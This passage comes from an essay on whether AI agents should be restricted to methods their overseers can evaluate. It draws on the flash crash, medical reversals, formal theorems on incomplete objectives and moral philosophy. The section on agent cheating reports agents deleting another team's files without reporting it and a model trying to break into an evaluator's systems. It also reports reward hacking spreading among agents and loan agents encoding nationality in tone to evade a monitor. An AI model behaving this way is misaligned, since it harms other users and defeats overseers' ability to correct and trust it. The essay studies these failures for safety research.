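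The readers' reactions are more worrying for advance approval. Reasons written by the process group changed more minds, but each change improved accuracy no more than a change prompted by other people's reasons. Most changes were improvements, so these readers gained overall. But an overseer shouldn't conclude that one agent's plans are better than another's because its explanations are more convincing.

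This experiment measures the drawbacks of judging by process but not the benefits. The tournament's only goal was accuracy, so the specification left nothing out and there were no side effects for a process score to prevent. The questions also had clear answers that arrived a few times a month, which is ideal for learning from results. An overseer under MONA would also rate individual actions rather than a person's habits over a month. Chang and colleagues tried only one version of each scheme and accept that better guidelines might have closed the gap. But their guidelines had been tested for three years, which is more testing than most hospitals could offer.

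### An ordinary sale in twenty minutes

Even an overseer who knows a method well knows it only at the speed and scale at which people have used it. On 6 May 2010 an American mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. The company was selling the contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the value of shares it held. According to the official report by two US regulators, quoted in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), it used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute.

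The company had made a similar sale before, combining manual trading with programs that used price, time and volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. The program it chose on 6 May used only volume and finished in about 20 minutes.

Selling adds to volume, so the program's own sales can raise its next sales target. The rule still seems prudent because a seller who takes a small share of a busy market shouldn't disturb it much. If 100,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program's target for the next is 9,000. If the buyers then rapidly trade those contracts among themselves and the volume doubles, the target rises to 18,000, although nobody new has arrived who wants to keep them. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed the initial selling. Then buyers ran short, and the trouble spread to individual shares.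 CNNMoney (2010) reported that the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points and that about $1 trillion of market value briefly disappeared.

The sale was not the only cause. Chilton (2010), a commissioner at one of the two regulators, says in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". Bad economic news from Europe had unsettled markets all day, and sellers were already having trouble finding buyers. *The Flash Crash*, a study of detailed trading records, found that high-frequency traders behaved on 6 May just as they had on the three days before, and concluded that they did not cause the crash. So it's hard to say how much of the damage came from the speed of the sale and how much from the state of the market. Either way, people were doing familiar things in conditions their experience didn't cover.

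Agents are often useful partly because they are fast, so this problem will be common. Hospitals have always moved patients between beds, perhaps twice a day. If an agent revised the whole plan every ten minutes, nurses would never finish handing over one patient before the next move. Scale can cause similar problems. One hospital can book agency nurses for a busy Friday without doing harm, but if forty hospitals use copies of the same agent, they may all try to book the same nurses.

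The director can deal with some of this by treating speed and quantity as part of the method. She would approve two rounds of bed moves a day, rather than bed moves in general, and raise the number gradually while she watches what happens. This precaution is easy to take, but it gives up some of the benefit she wanted from the agent. It also leaves her with fewer familiar methods, since a method that runs ten times faster than before has no record at that speed.

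### Whether the premise needs only a comparison

A supporter of the argument could accept nearly all of this evidence and still defend premise 2, which only requires people to judge familiar methods less badly than novel strategies. More precisely, the overseer's error J(m) − V(m), the amount by which she overrates a method, must be smaller on average for the familiar methods she approves than for the novel strategies she would otherwise let through. A long record also offers some protection even when she doesn't understand a method at all, because people abandon practices that cause obvious disasters. A hospital may be wrong about how much good a treatment does, but surely it would have noticed if the treatment were killing people.

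A statistical rule of thumb shows how strong this protection can be. If a method has been used N times independently without a disaster, the chance of disaster per use is below about 3/N, with 95 per cent confidence. After 30,000 uses, that is less than one in 10,000. The rule gives no such limit for a novel strategy, because it has never been used. The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed a disaster and that the next use will resemble the earlier ones. In the year before the flash crash, traders had made only two single-day sales of E-Minis as large as the one on 6 May, too few for the rule to give a useful limit.

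Medical reversals offer a way to check whether people would notice harm from a familiar method, and sometimes doctors did. In the 1940s they began giving hormones to women after the menopause. By the 1970s studies had linked oestrogen taken alone to cancer of the womb lining, so doctors added a second hormone to counter it. But hormone therapy was among the most widely prescribed treatments by the 1990s, and it took a large randomised trial to show that its risks and benefits made it unsuitable for preventing chronic disease. A later review found no effect on the overall risk of death, so the supporter can fairly say that decades of use had not hidden a large rise in deaths.

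Other harms stayed hidden for longer than the reply suggests. In the 1970s hospitals began threading a catheter into the artery that leads to the lungs, to monitor patients with failing hearts. Some doctors questioned its safety, but it remained in use until a trial in 2005 found adverse events in 22 per cent of patients who had the catheter and 12 per cent of those who didn't. Death rates were about the same. A doctor who used the catheter on all her sickest patients would have seen the adverse events but had no equally sick patients without it for comparison.

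Heart bypass surgery is a harder case for the reply, because the harm was death. In the 1990s many surgeons returned to operating on the beating heart, after non-randomised studies linked this to better early results. In one of the trials that Herrera-Perez and colleagues describe, patients who had beating-heart surgery were 28 per cent more likely to die within five years than those whose surgeons stopped the heart. A larger trial found no difference, but two reviews that pooled the evidence found more long-term deaths after beating-heart surgery. Surgeons see the early results within weeks, but a death four years later looks like the result of the heart disease the patient already had.

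Long use therefore tends to expose harms that come quickly and differ clearly from what would have happened anyway. Harms that are slow, or that look like the original problem, can go unnoticed through decades of use. Familiar methods still have an advantage over novel ones, because a novel method can cause both kinds of harm and nobody has had the chance to notice either. The advantage is largest for sudden disasters, which many supporters of the argument fear most.

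The figures in *A decade of reversal* suggest that careful testing can count for more than long use, though they don't show that unfamiliar methods are safer. Of the 981 articles on new practices, 756, or 77 per cent, found the new practice better than standard care, while only 38 per cent of those on established practices reaffirmed them. But new treatments usually reach a large trial because earlier studies went well, whereas old ones may be tested because somebody doubts them. The new treatments also came from people trying to help patients, not from a search for the highest score on an incomplete specification.

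The comparative reply also works only for methods with a record, while the overseer is supposed to be able to approve new methods too, as long as she understands them. In the gym programmes, every forecaster could follow what the messages were meant to do, but no programme had a record, and the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than a guess of no effect. A director who wants the protection of long use has to keep the agent to methods that hospitals have already tried, at about the same speed and in similar conditions. This is much stricter than letting her approve anything whose purpose she can see.

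## Why strategies found by optimization are hard to judge in advance

A novel strategy has no track record, so the medical director can judge it only by working out what it will do. Under premise 3, she can't reliably predict its side effects, and under premise 1, she won't see them in the score. This is dangerous only if training tends to find strategies that have bad side effects, not just strategies that are strange. Two separate mechanisms can lead training to such harmful strategies.

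One reason these strategies are hard to judge in advance is that optimization searches so many options. An agent that has to put twelve tasks in order can arrange them in about 479 million ways, and the director overseeing it may have seen a few dozen. Training tries far more than a few dozen, so it reaches arrangements that nobody has considered. These unfamiliar strategies aren't necessarily harmful.

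The other reason is that training keeps whatever scores best, and one way to score well is to take staff, time or care away from something the score doesn't count. Such a strategy doesn't have to be new. The English eye clinic that cancelled follow-up appointments to meet its target for new ones used a method any manager would recognise.

The safety argument depends on combining a wide search with selection, because together they may produce harms that the director doesn't recognise. Selection alone would often produce harms she could spot and veto, and a wide search alone would produce strange strategies.

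Suppose that the score R and U, the value it omits, both follow bell curves across the possible plans, with a correlation of −0.3, so that plans with higher scores tend to be somewhat worse in other ways. If an agent tries N plans and keeps the one with the highest score, U falls on average by 0.3 × E[max_N] standard deviations, where E[max_N] is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. That is 0.46 for ten plans, 0.97 for a thousand and 1.46 for a million. A wider search makes side effects worse only where high scores come at the expense of something else, so if the correlation is zero, U doesn't get worse on average however many plans the agent tries.

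Even then, the true value, V, can rise. With a correlation of −0.3, selection lowers V overall only if U varies more than 3.3 times as widely as R. With bell curves, the trade-off also stays the same however far the agent goes, but real trade-offs often get steeper.

### Where the omitted value goes

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove results about such trade-offs. In their model, a human cares about L attributes of the world and prefers more of each. A robot's score counts only J of them, where J is less than L, and rises with each one it counts. The attributes compete for limited resources, so once that limit is reached, the robot can increase one only by reducing another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot raises its score until it reaches the maximum or gets arbitrarily close to it.

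Their first theorem is that if the robot settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the score is at its minimum there. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a counted attribute. That would raise its score, so the state would not be final.

Suppose the hospital has 100 staff hours to divide between speed and aftercare. If x hours go to speed, the score is R = √x and the omitted value is U = √(100 − x), so

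V = √x + √(100 − x).

Because of the square roots, each extra hour on either task helps less than the one before. The hospital starts with 10 hours on speed and 90 on aftercare, and the agent's reward depends only on speed.

| Hours on speed / aftercare | Score (speed) | Omitted value (aftercare) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 90 | 3.2 | 9.5 | 12.6 |
| 50 / 50 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 90 / 10 | 9.5 | 3.2 | 12.6 |
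| 100 / 0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

Optimization helps at first. The hospital was neglecting speed, and moving hours to it until the split is even raises the true value from 12.6 to 14.1. After that, every hour moved does more harm than good. At 90/10, patients are no better off than they were at the start. Moving the last hour out of aftercare adds 0.05 to speed and takes 1 from aftercare. The score rises throughout, so a director who sees only the score can't tell that the hospital has passed its best point. She has also seen the first forty hours moved bring real improvements, which would make most people trust the agent more.

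The first theorem doesn't establish how bad the final state is, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that it might not be bad at all. Their second theorem gives two conditions under which optimizing any incomplete score will eventually push the human's utility below any chosen level, however low. First, the possible states that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that going too far in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than the chosen level. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The staff-hours example fails the second condition, because aftercare can't go below zero hours and the true value can't go below 10. A hospital where neglect did active damage, rather than merely no good, would be closer to meeting the theorem's conditions.

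Both theorems hold whatever method the robot uses to optimize, so they don't depend on novelty. But they assume that every omitted attribute competes with the counted ones, and I expect a hospital manager would object to that assumption.

Patients who get no aftercare often come back to the emergency department and lengthen the queue. If enough of them returned, an agent rewarded for speed alone would keep some aftercare, and the first theorem would not apply.

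The theorems also assume that optimization runs to the end. An agent that stopped at 50/50 would have only improved the outcome, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among works that discuss limiting optimization for this reason. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two other remedies. The first is for the agent to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in a suitably chosen score is a real gain. In the example, the agent could then change nothing, because all 100 hours are in use. The second is for the human to keep revising the score to count whatever matters most at the moment, which in the example means speed until the even split and aftercare from then on. This works if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the human to keep up. It also requires the human to know how aftercare is doing,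 and often nobody is monitoring side effects.

An agent can pursue the wrong thing even when its score leaves nothing out, so omissions are only one reason R and V can diverge. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the score attaches a small reward to a stepping stone on the way to the real goal. Reaching the goal brings a large reward once but commits the agent to a long stretch of ordinary states afterwards, so the agent gets more reward on average by staying on the stepping stone.

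### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the game's history, and won four. On move 37 of the second game, it played a move that most professionals would not have considered. Google DeepMind, which built the program, puts the chance of such a move at 1 in 10,000. Lee took unusually long to reply. By the middle of the game, AlphaGo calculated that it was winning, while the professional commentators couldn't tell who was ahead.

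Go players have close to ideal conditions for learning to judge moves, with fixed rules, thousands of games and a clear result at the end of each, yet they failed to foresee how good move 37 was. The move is therefore evidence about the benefits lost under the restriction, which belongs under premise 4. Because it harmed nobody, it doesn't show that unforeseen strategies are dangerous.

Some of AlphaGo's other moves better illustrate the effect of selection. The program maximized its chance of winning and ignored the margin, so it would take a 99 per cent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 per cent chance of winning by twenty. Move 167 of the same game looked like a blatant mistake to commentators, but one professional suggested that such slack-looking moves might be signs that AlphaGo had already secured the win. AlphaGo was giving up points to make winning slightly more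 certain, and nobody minded because the margin didn't matter to them either.

### A circuit that worked on one chip

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary search to design an electronic circuit. The search began with random wirings of a chip whose cells a computer can rewire. The computer loaded each wiring onto the real chip, scored it on how well its output distinguished a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, and bred the next generation from the best. Thompson gave the search 100 cells and no clock, the steady pulse that engineers normally use to synchronize a circuit.

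After several thousand generations, the circuit told the tones apart almost perfectly, but it was very hard to explain how. A few cells had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a fixed value. The search had apparently used physical effects that digital designers ignore. The circuit also did worse on a different part of the same chip and worked reliably only across a range of about ten degrees Celsius.

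This example is closer to what premise 3 describes. An engineer with the wiring diagram could not have worked out what the circuit did, let alone when it would stop working. The score left out performance on other chips and at other temperatures, and the circuit did poorly on both. It isn't clear that the search traded these away for a higher score, as the agent trades away aftercare. The circuit may have done poorly only because the search didn't select for them.

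An overseer might still have guessed the weakness without understanding the circuit. Anyone who knows that a search tested its candidates on one chip in one room can predict that the winner may fail on another chip or in another room, and Thompson checked for this. If the director knows what the score omits, she knows where to look for side effects, but only for the omissions she has thought of.

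Thompson had deliberately left out the clock to see what evolution could do without the usual rules of design. Those rules, which include using a clock and clean on-off signals, leave some of the silicon's capabilities unused. Engineers follow them largely because they make it possible to predict how a circuit will behave. Electronics has rewarded methods people can evaluate for decades, and it has kept advancing.

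### Cognitive uncontainability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in some domain if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do (*Cognitive uncontainability*, 2015). A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice within the game, but the novice can be quite sure that it won't tip the board over. Noughts and crosses, by contrast, is so small that a person who knows the basic strategies can hold even a perfect player to a draw.

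The classic reason an optimizer's strategies are hard to predict is that it is more intelligent than the people judging it. Anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play at least as well by making those moves. But Yudkowsky notes that an agent less capable than a person can also be unpredictable if it searches among possible solutions that people reason about poorly. Thompson's evolutionary search is an example, since it used no knowledge of electronics.

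The director doesn't have to predict an agent's strategy to approve it in advance, because she will see the proposal. A more relevant problem is what Yudkowsky calls *strong* uncontainability, where an agent uses facts we don't know, so we wouldn't recognise its strategy as good even when we saw it. He imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the eleventh century who wants a cooler house. They would understand how running river water over the walls could help, but not how the device in the sketch could.

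That person would presumably reject the air conditioner, and the worst result would be that they stayed hot. A plan is more dangerous when an overseer understands why it looks good but not how it does harm. Suppose the eleventh-century householder sees the machine running, feels the cold air and approves. Many twentieth-century cooling machines used chlorofluorocarbons, which chemists had chosen because they were neither poisonous nor flammable. Decades later, these chemicals turned out to damage the ozone layer. Nobody in the eleventh century could have asked about that risk, and the chemists didn't think to ask about it either.

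When an agent is strongly uncontainable, its overseer may reject good strategies or approve ones with hidden side effects. Which of these happens depends more on her approval rule than on the agent.

### Rating ideas before anyone tries them

Two studies measured how well experts judge AI research proposals that nobody has carried out. The first, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), used 43 ideas for research on language models, 24 from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and 19 from human researchers. Experts had already rated the ideas out of ten without knowing where they came from. Forty-three researchers were then each randomly assigned one idea, spent an average of 103 hours carrying it out, and wrote a short paper on the results. A panel of 58 experts scored the papers, also out of ten and without knowing where the ideas came from.

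| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.8 | 4.8 | −0.1 |
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.0 | 4.1 | −1.9 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 | −2.0 |

The last column comes close to measuring how much experts overrate each kind of proposal, which is what the comparative version of premise 2 requires. Experts overrated the AI ideas by much more, and the difference was statistically significant on all four measures that both rounds used. The AI ideas ended up scoring slightly lower, but that difference was not significant when each idea was counted once.

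The reviewers' comments suggest why. Before the researchers tested the ideas, reviewers often assumed that a method would succeed and asked how exciting that would be. Afterwards they noticed missing comparisons, results that didn't generalize and heavy computing requirements, problems almost nobody had raised earlier. The researchers had made small changes to the ideas, such as replacing human evaluation with automatic scoring in six AI projects, but the result was the same without those six.

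The human ideas kept their scores on average, but this does not show that experts judged each one well. For most measures, an idea's ratings before and after were only weakly correlated. All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, and every reviewer could follow them. Nobody had trained the system to score well with these reviewers, as reinforcement learning would. The AI ideas were unfamiliar but not heavily optimized, and experts still overrated them.

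Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked experts which of two published ideas for the same problem had done better on a set of standard tests. Twenty-five researchers judged 45 pairs, with five judging each pair and spending about nine minutes on it. The majority verdict was right 48.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Using only the best expert on each topic, chosen after the fact, raised this to 60.0 per cent.

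Wen and colleagues describe these pairs as challenging, and 22 right out of 45 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 35 to 63 per cent, so the experts may have had some skill. They were often misled when the more mathematically complex idea was the worse one, which is discouraging for anyone who has to approve sophisticated plans. But people devised these ideas, so the study shows that new methods are hard to judge no matter who or what finds them. It also covers only measured performance. If experts can't tell which idea will get the higher R, there is little reason to think they can estimate U.

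Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs of research ideas and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It correctly judged 64.4 per cent of the pairs the experts had seen, which was better than the experts did, and 77 per cent of a larger set of 1,585. Leading models without that training did no better than chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) attempts the same task with much smaller models and 11,488 pairs.

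A director could use a forecaster like this, but it wouldn't quite give her methods she could evaluate. The model worked when trained on outcomes alone but performed near chance when trained to write out its reasoning first, so she would have a prediction without reasons she could check. She would also need thousands of past outcomes to train it, so like any statistical formula, it wouldn't help with side effects nobody recorded.

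### How often agents cheat

Current AI agents regularly find ways to score well that their users would reject. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported that, averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on ordinary tasks in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and warns that the margins of error are wide. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

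In tests of hacking ability, models have to break into a simulated system within set rules. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, found that every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. When a configuration error made a task impossible, one model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

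These results are good evidence for premise 1 and for selection, because agents exploit gaps in a score or a set of rules. They are weaker evidence for premise 3, because Gray Swan and AISI can count only the cheating that a person or monitoring program recognises. Deleting another team's files, for example, is easy to condemn once discovered, and a director who saw it proposed would reject it.

The variation in cheating rates between models also counts against any simple link between strong optimization and harm. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most capable models and cheats least. AISI found no clear trend with capability, and concluded that the details of training matter greatly, including training meant to align a model with its developers' intentions. Developers can apparently make recognisable cheating rare without restricting an agent to methods people can evaluate. These tests can't measure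 whether that also makes unrecognised cheating rare.

### Harmless novelties and obvious harms

A sceptic can reply that most novel strategies are harmless, and this is probably true of the full range of strategies an agent could come up with. Reordering twelve tasks, for example, will usually make little difference to anyone. The user reports collected in Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* support this, although they cover misbehaviour rather than novelty. An automatic classifier rated 79 per cent of the 3,607 unverified incidents as negligible or minor and 3.4 per cent as severe.

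Training selects strategies by their scores, not at random. Suppose that no honest strategy gets more than 90 per cent of patients out within four hours, and that one strategy in a thousand beats this by harmful means. Someone who chose a single strategy at random would almost never pick a harmful one. But an agent that samples 1,000 strategies has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one, and an agent that samples 5,000 has a 99.3 per cent chance. If the agent finds one, it keeps it because it scores highest. The risk therefore depends on the share of harmful strategies among those with the best scores, which can be large even when harmful strategies are very rare overall.

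The calculation depends on harmful strategies outscoring honest ones. Selection gives harmful strategies no advantage when honest work can reach the top score, as it can on a programming task with thorough tests. If honest work cannot reach the target, only harmful strategies can, and AISI's impossible task is an extreme case of this.

The sceptic's better point is that many harms, like late registration, are obvious once seen, so the director could veto them. AISI says it can still often detect cheating by combining manual review with an automatic monitor, but expects this to get harder as models improve.

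A veto is less effective if the search continues afterwards. Suppose ten harmful strategies outscore every honest one, and the director can recognise nine of them as harmful. She rejects those nine as they come up, and the agent settles on the tenth, which she fails to recognise. It would be wiser to treat the first few vetoes as a sign that the score may be flawed, and to fix it or stop the search.

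Rejecting a cheat may not get rid of it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on more than 20,000 AI agents that could see their teammates' work. When agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Among those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. Forty hospitals with copies of the same agent might therefore have to reject late registration many times.

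"Once seen" can also mean after the damage has happened, as when everyone could see what the eye clinic had done after its patients lost their sight. For the director, the useful test is whether a harm is obvious in the proposal, as it is with late registration but not with the plan of forty small changes.

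## A precaution or a different goal

Suppose the medical director turns down the plan of forty small changes because she can't tell what it will do. A colleague understands exactly what it will do, but also turns it down because he thinks nobody should run a hospital that way. If someone proved that the plan was harmless, only the director would drop her objection. Supporters of the safety argument usually present the restriction on methods as a precaution, which is the director's reason.

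### Two readings and three tests

On the first reading, the overseer is a hedger, who cares only about results and rules out some methods because she is unsure what they would do. On the second reading, she values the method itself, regardless of its results.

To make this exact, split U, the value that the score misses, into two parts:

U(s) = E(s) + K(s).

E(s) is the value of the strategy's side effects, and K(s) is the value the overseer places on using that strategy regardless of its effects. For a hedger, K is zero for every strategy, so two strategies with the same effects are equally good. The restriction leaves the goal unchanged only for a hedger. On the second reading, the choice of method is part of the overseer's goal, so any specification that ignores it is incomplete.

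One way to tell a precaution from a different goal is to imagine that a perfectly reliable source certifies that the discovered strategy has no side effects. In the earlier figures, better staffing got 88 per cent of patients out within four hours and the discovered strategy got 97 per cent out. If neither has side effects, a hedger chooses the discovered strategy for the extra nine percentage points. An overseer who still refuses it must value the familiar method for its own sake, by more than nine points. If the director objects that nurses would resent a plan they couldn't follow, the certificate already covers her objection, because resentment is a side effect. But if she says that nurses ought to have a say in how they work, even if they would never mind having none, she has a different goal from the hedger.

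The certificate has to cover side effects as well as the score. Farquhar and colleagues suggest an overseer could get help from a prediction market, but warn that traders who notice a cheat may simply forecast the high reward it will earn. No honest source could certify late registration, because it produces a false record, which is one of the things the director wants to avoid.

A second test is whether someone would relax the restriction when the specification improves. Suppose the hospital starts timing when patients arrive, and also counts those who return within a month. A hedger would now let the agent change discharge times without asking her first, because the harm she feared would show up in the score. She would keep the restriction wherever the score still omits something, such as the effect on other wards. Her colleague would have no reason to relax the restriction.

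Farquhar and colleagues pass this test. They do not object to move 37, because the reward in Go leaves nothing out, and they consider their method most valuable where people cannot confidently evaluate either outcomes or the steps towards them.

The third test is whether the overseer drops a familiar method that turns out to be harmful. If a trial showed that sending patients home earlier in the day made more of them ill again, a hedger would stop approving it, however long hospitals had done it. This test is weaker than the other two because anyone who gives a method limited weight will drop it once the harm is large enough. It mostly identifies people who are attached to a practice because it is theirs.

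Real overseers are harder to classify, because a hedger may reject a certificate when she doubts its source, or keep a restriction for years because nobody reviewed it. A better test is to ask an overseer what evidence would make her lift the restriction, since one who can't name any probably isn't hedging.

### What makes an act right, and how to decide

Moral philosophers have long argued about a similar arrangement. Act utilitarianism is the view that an act is right if no alternative would do more good. Critics objected that nobody could live by it. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, answered that these critics had confused an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for deciding what to do.

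Bales retells their complaint in *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* (1973), the Polish version of his article. Someone who stops to compare the merits of saving and not saving a drowning man has in effect chosen not to save him. Calculating is also an act, so a person choosing between A and B has a third option, C, working out which is better, and a fourth, D, thinking about whether to do A, B or C, and so on without end. Bales thinks these difficulties count against using act utilitarianism as a procedure, but that it could still be true as an account of what makes acts right.

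A hedger likewise separates the standard for a good strategy from the procedure for choosing one. Her standard is the strategy's true value, V, and her procedure is to approve only methods she can evaluate. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, calls the ethical version of this separation indirect utilitarianism.

Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, gives several reasons for not deciding case by case. People may not know their options, what each could lead to, or how good or likely those outcomes are. Finding out can take more time and effort than it is worth. In his example, someone spends months choosing between two cheap bicycles and meanwhile loses 45 minutes every working day by walking. People also make mistakes, especially in their own favour. Nobody could trust a neighbour who would steal or break a promise whenever he convinced himself it was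 for the best. According to Hooker, virtually all consequentialists (people who judge acts or rules by their consequences) therefore recommend common-sense rules for everyday decisions.

The reliable source would remove most of these reasons, but trust is a partial exception. If only the director has seen the certificate, nurses and patients still have to guess whether she will keep her word. She might therefore keep some rules after her own doubts had gone, at least until others could check the certificate too. She would still be a hedger, because she would keep the rules for their effects.

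### Moore's argument for keeping rules

The philosopher G. E. Moore gave an early version of the hedger's argument in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He argues that if an established rule is useful in the large majority of cases, breaking it is probably wrong in any particular case, and he doubts that anyone can foresee effects well enough to outweigh that probability. He adds that people who are thinking of breaking a rule usually want something they would gain by it, which biases their judgement. Moore accepts that breaking the rule would be best in some cases, but he concludes that because "we can never know which those cases are", we should never break it.

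This can be true even of a fairly good judge. Suppose, for illustration, that keeping a rule is best in 95 per cent of cases, and that the director correctly classifies 80 per cent of both ordinary and exceptional cases. In 1,000 cases she will spot 40 of the 50 real exceptions but mistake 190 of the 950 ordinary cases for exceptions. So when she thinks she has found an exception, she is right only 40 times out of 230, or 17 per cent of the time. She would need to be more than 95 per cent accurate for that judgement to be more likely right than wrong. If training has taught the agent to propose things that look like exceptions to her, she will do even worse.

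Moore compares probabilities and gives less attention to the size of the benefits and harms. If each real exception did more than 4.75 times as much good as each mistake did harm, the director would do better on average by trusting her judgement, even though she would usually be wrong. "Never" is therefore too strong as a general conclusion, though it may be right where a mistake could kill someone.

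He also argues that breaking a rule sets an example, even when breaking it is right. Other people notice how the act resembles ordinary wrongdoing and overlook what made it different, and the person who broke the rule finds it easier to break again. If the director lets one certified plan skip the usual sign-off, other departments may start skipping it without a certificate. An accurate certificate would have to account for this side effect too.

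Moore limits his advice to rules that are generally useful and generally practised. Where no such rule exists, he thinks people should weigh the likely effects directly. His argument therefore supports keeping to methods with a long record, but gives little support for approving a new method because the overseer can follow its steps. It also assumes that people know which rules are useful, and the medical reversals show that whole professions can be wrong about that.

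### When breaking the rule is clearly better

The usual objection to this kind of rule-following is that if a rule exists only to bring about good results, it makes no sense to keep it when breaking it would clearly be better. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* calls this the "rule worship" objection to rule utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if it follows the most useful rules. The objection is more serious for a rule utilitarian than for a hedger, because a hedger doesn't think that following the rule makes an act right.

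Suppose a coach crashes and forty injured people are on their way to the hospital. The agent proposes treating the less serious cases in the day-surgery unit, which has never taken emergency patients. The rule allows only methods the hospital has tried before, but the director is sure the plan would help.

Moore would reply that feeling sure isn't enough. That is a good reply when people's confidence is a poor guide, as Kahneman's was when he assessed officer candidates, but it is less convincing here because the benefit is immediate and anyone in the ambulance bay can see the need.

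The director can reply better by deciding in advance when the rule doesn't apply. She could exempt major incidents and lift the rule for any method that passes a small trial. The rule would then depend on evidence, and she couldn't fairly be accused of worshipping it.

Bales reports a further objection from the critics. Someone who uses rules of thumb must still decide, each time, whether to follow the rule or examine the case. If she examines it, she is back to calculating, and if she doesn't, it is hard to see what justifies following the rule in this case. But the director can choose the exemptions before any proposal reaches her, and she can choose ones that staff will recognise at once, like a coach crash. The agent's claim that a case is exceptional shouldn't count, because training might teach it to make that claim whenever that would win approval. She will miss some good exceptions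 this way, but premise 4 already includes that loss among the disadvantages.

### Reasons that perfect foresight would not remove

Some objections to a method would remain even if we knew what its results would be. Bales quotes an example from the philosopher Richard Brandt, in which you hire a boy to mow your lawn and he asks for his money when he has finished. If only results mattered, you should pay him only if you couldn't find a better use for the money. Most people would say that he is entitled to it, even if they knew exactly how much good it could do elsewhere. A rule utilitarian would say this is because keeping agreements is useful, while others would say that the boy simply has a right to be paid.

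In another of Brandt's examples, a Frenchman lives in wartime England, where the government has asked everyone to save fuel by keeping their rooms no warmer than 50°F (10°C). He expects almost everyone to comply, so he reasons that heating his own room to 70°F (21°C) will make him comfortable without affecting the war effort. Even if his forecast is accurate, he is leaving other people to make a sacrifice that he won't share.

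The hospital has similar cases. If a patient refuses a drug, nobody is entitled to give it to her just because it is certified to help her. It would also be unfair for the agent to keep things moving by always making the people who never complain wait longest, even if the source certified that nobody's health would suffer. And if the hospital postpones a patient's operation, it owes her an explanation from someone who can defend the decision. One reason is that explaining decisions exposes mistakes, and perfect foresight would remove that reason. But the patient could reasonably want to know why the hospital chose her, even if the choice was correct.

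Farquhar and colleagues built one of their three test environments around a rule of this kind. An agent reviews invented loan applications and is not supposed to use the applicant's nationality. It first writes a summary, which a monitor penalises for any mention of nationality, and then decides from the summary alone. In the data, the correct decision matches the applicant's cash flow 70 per cent of the time and their nationality 100 per cent of the time, so an agent that ignores the rule can always be right.

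Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning beat the best score possible without using nationality. They described applicants of different nationalities in slightly warmer or cooler terms, then based their decisions on the tone. Agents trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

Farquhar and colleagues use the task to study hidden reasoning. The bank's rule against using nationality could be either a precaution or a different goal. It is a precaution against a bad score if the bank suspects that the "correct" decisions reflect past prejudice. If the bank would refuse to use nationality even if it accurately predicted who repays, the goal is fairness.

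A designer can include some of these values in the score. Hooker points out that consequentialists can count equality as part of a good outcome, or give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. The hospital could do this by scoring how evenly it spreads waiting time among patients. Some consequentialists treat certain kinds of acts as bad in themselves, though Hooker prefers theories that don't need that assumption. Consent is harder to score as an outcome, because it matters whether anyone asked the patient, not just whether she ended up better off.

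These reasons rule out different methods than ignorance does. The bank may forbid using nationality even though its use is easy to evaluate, and a roster that nobody understands may violate no one's rights. If the director combines both kinds of objection in a single approval score, she won't know which refusals to reconsider when the specification improves. It would be better to keep a separate list of things the agent may not do even with a certificate.

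### What the agent learns

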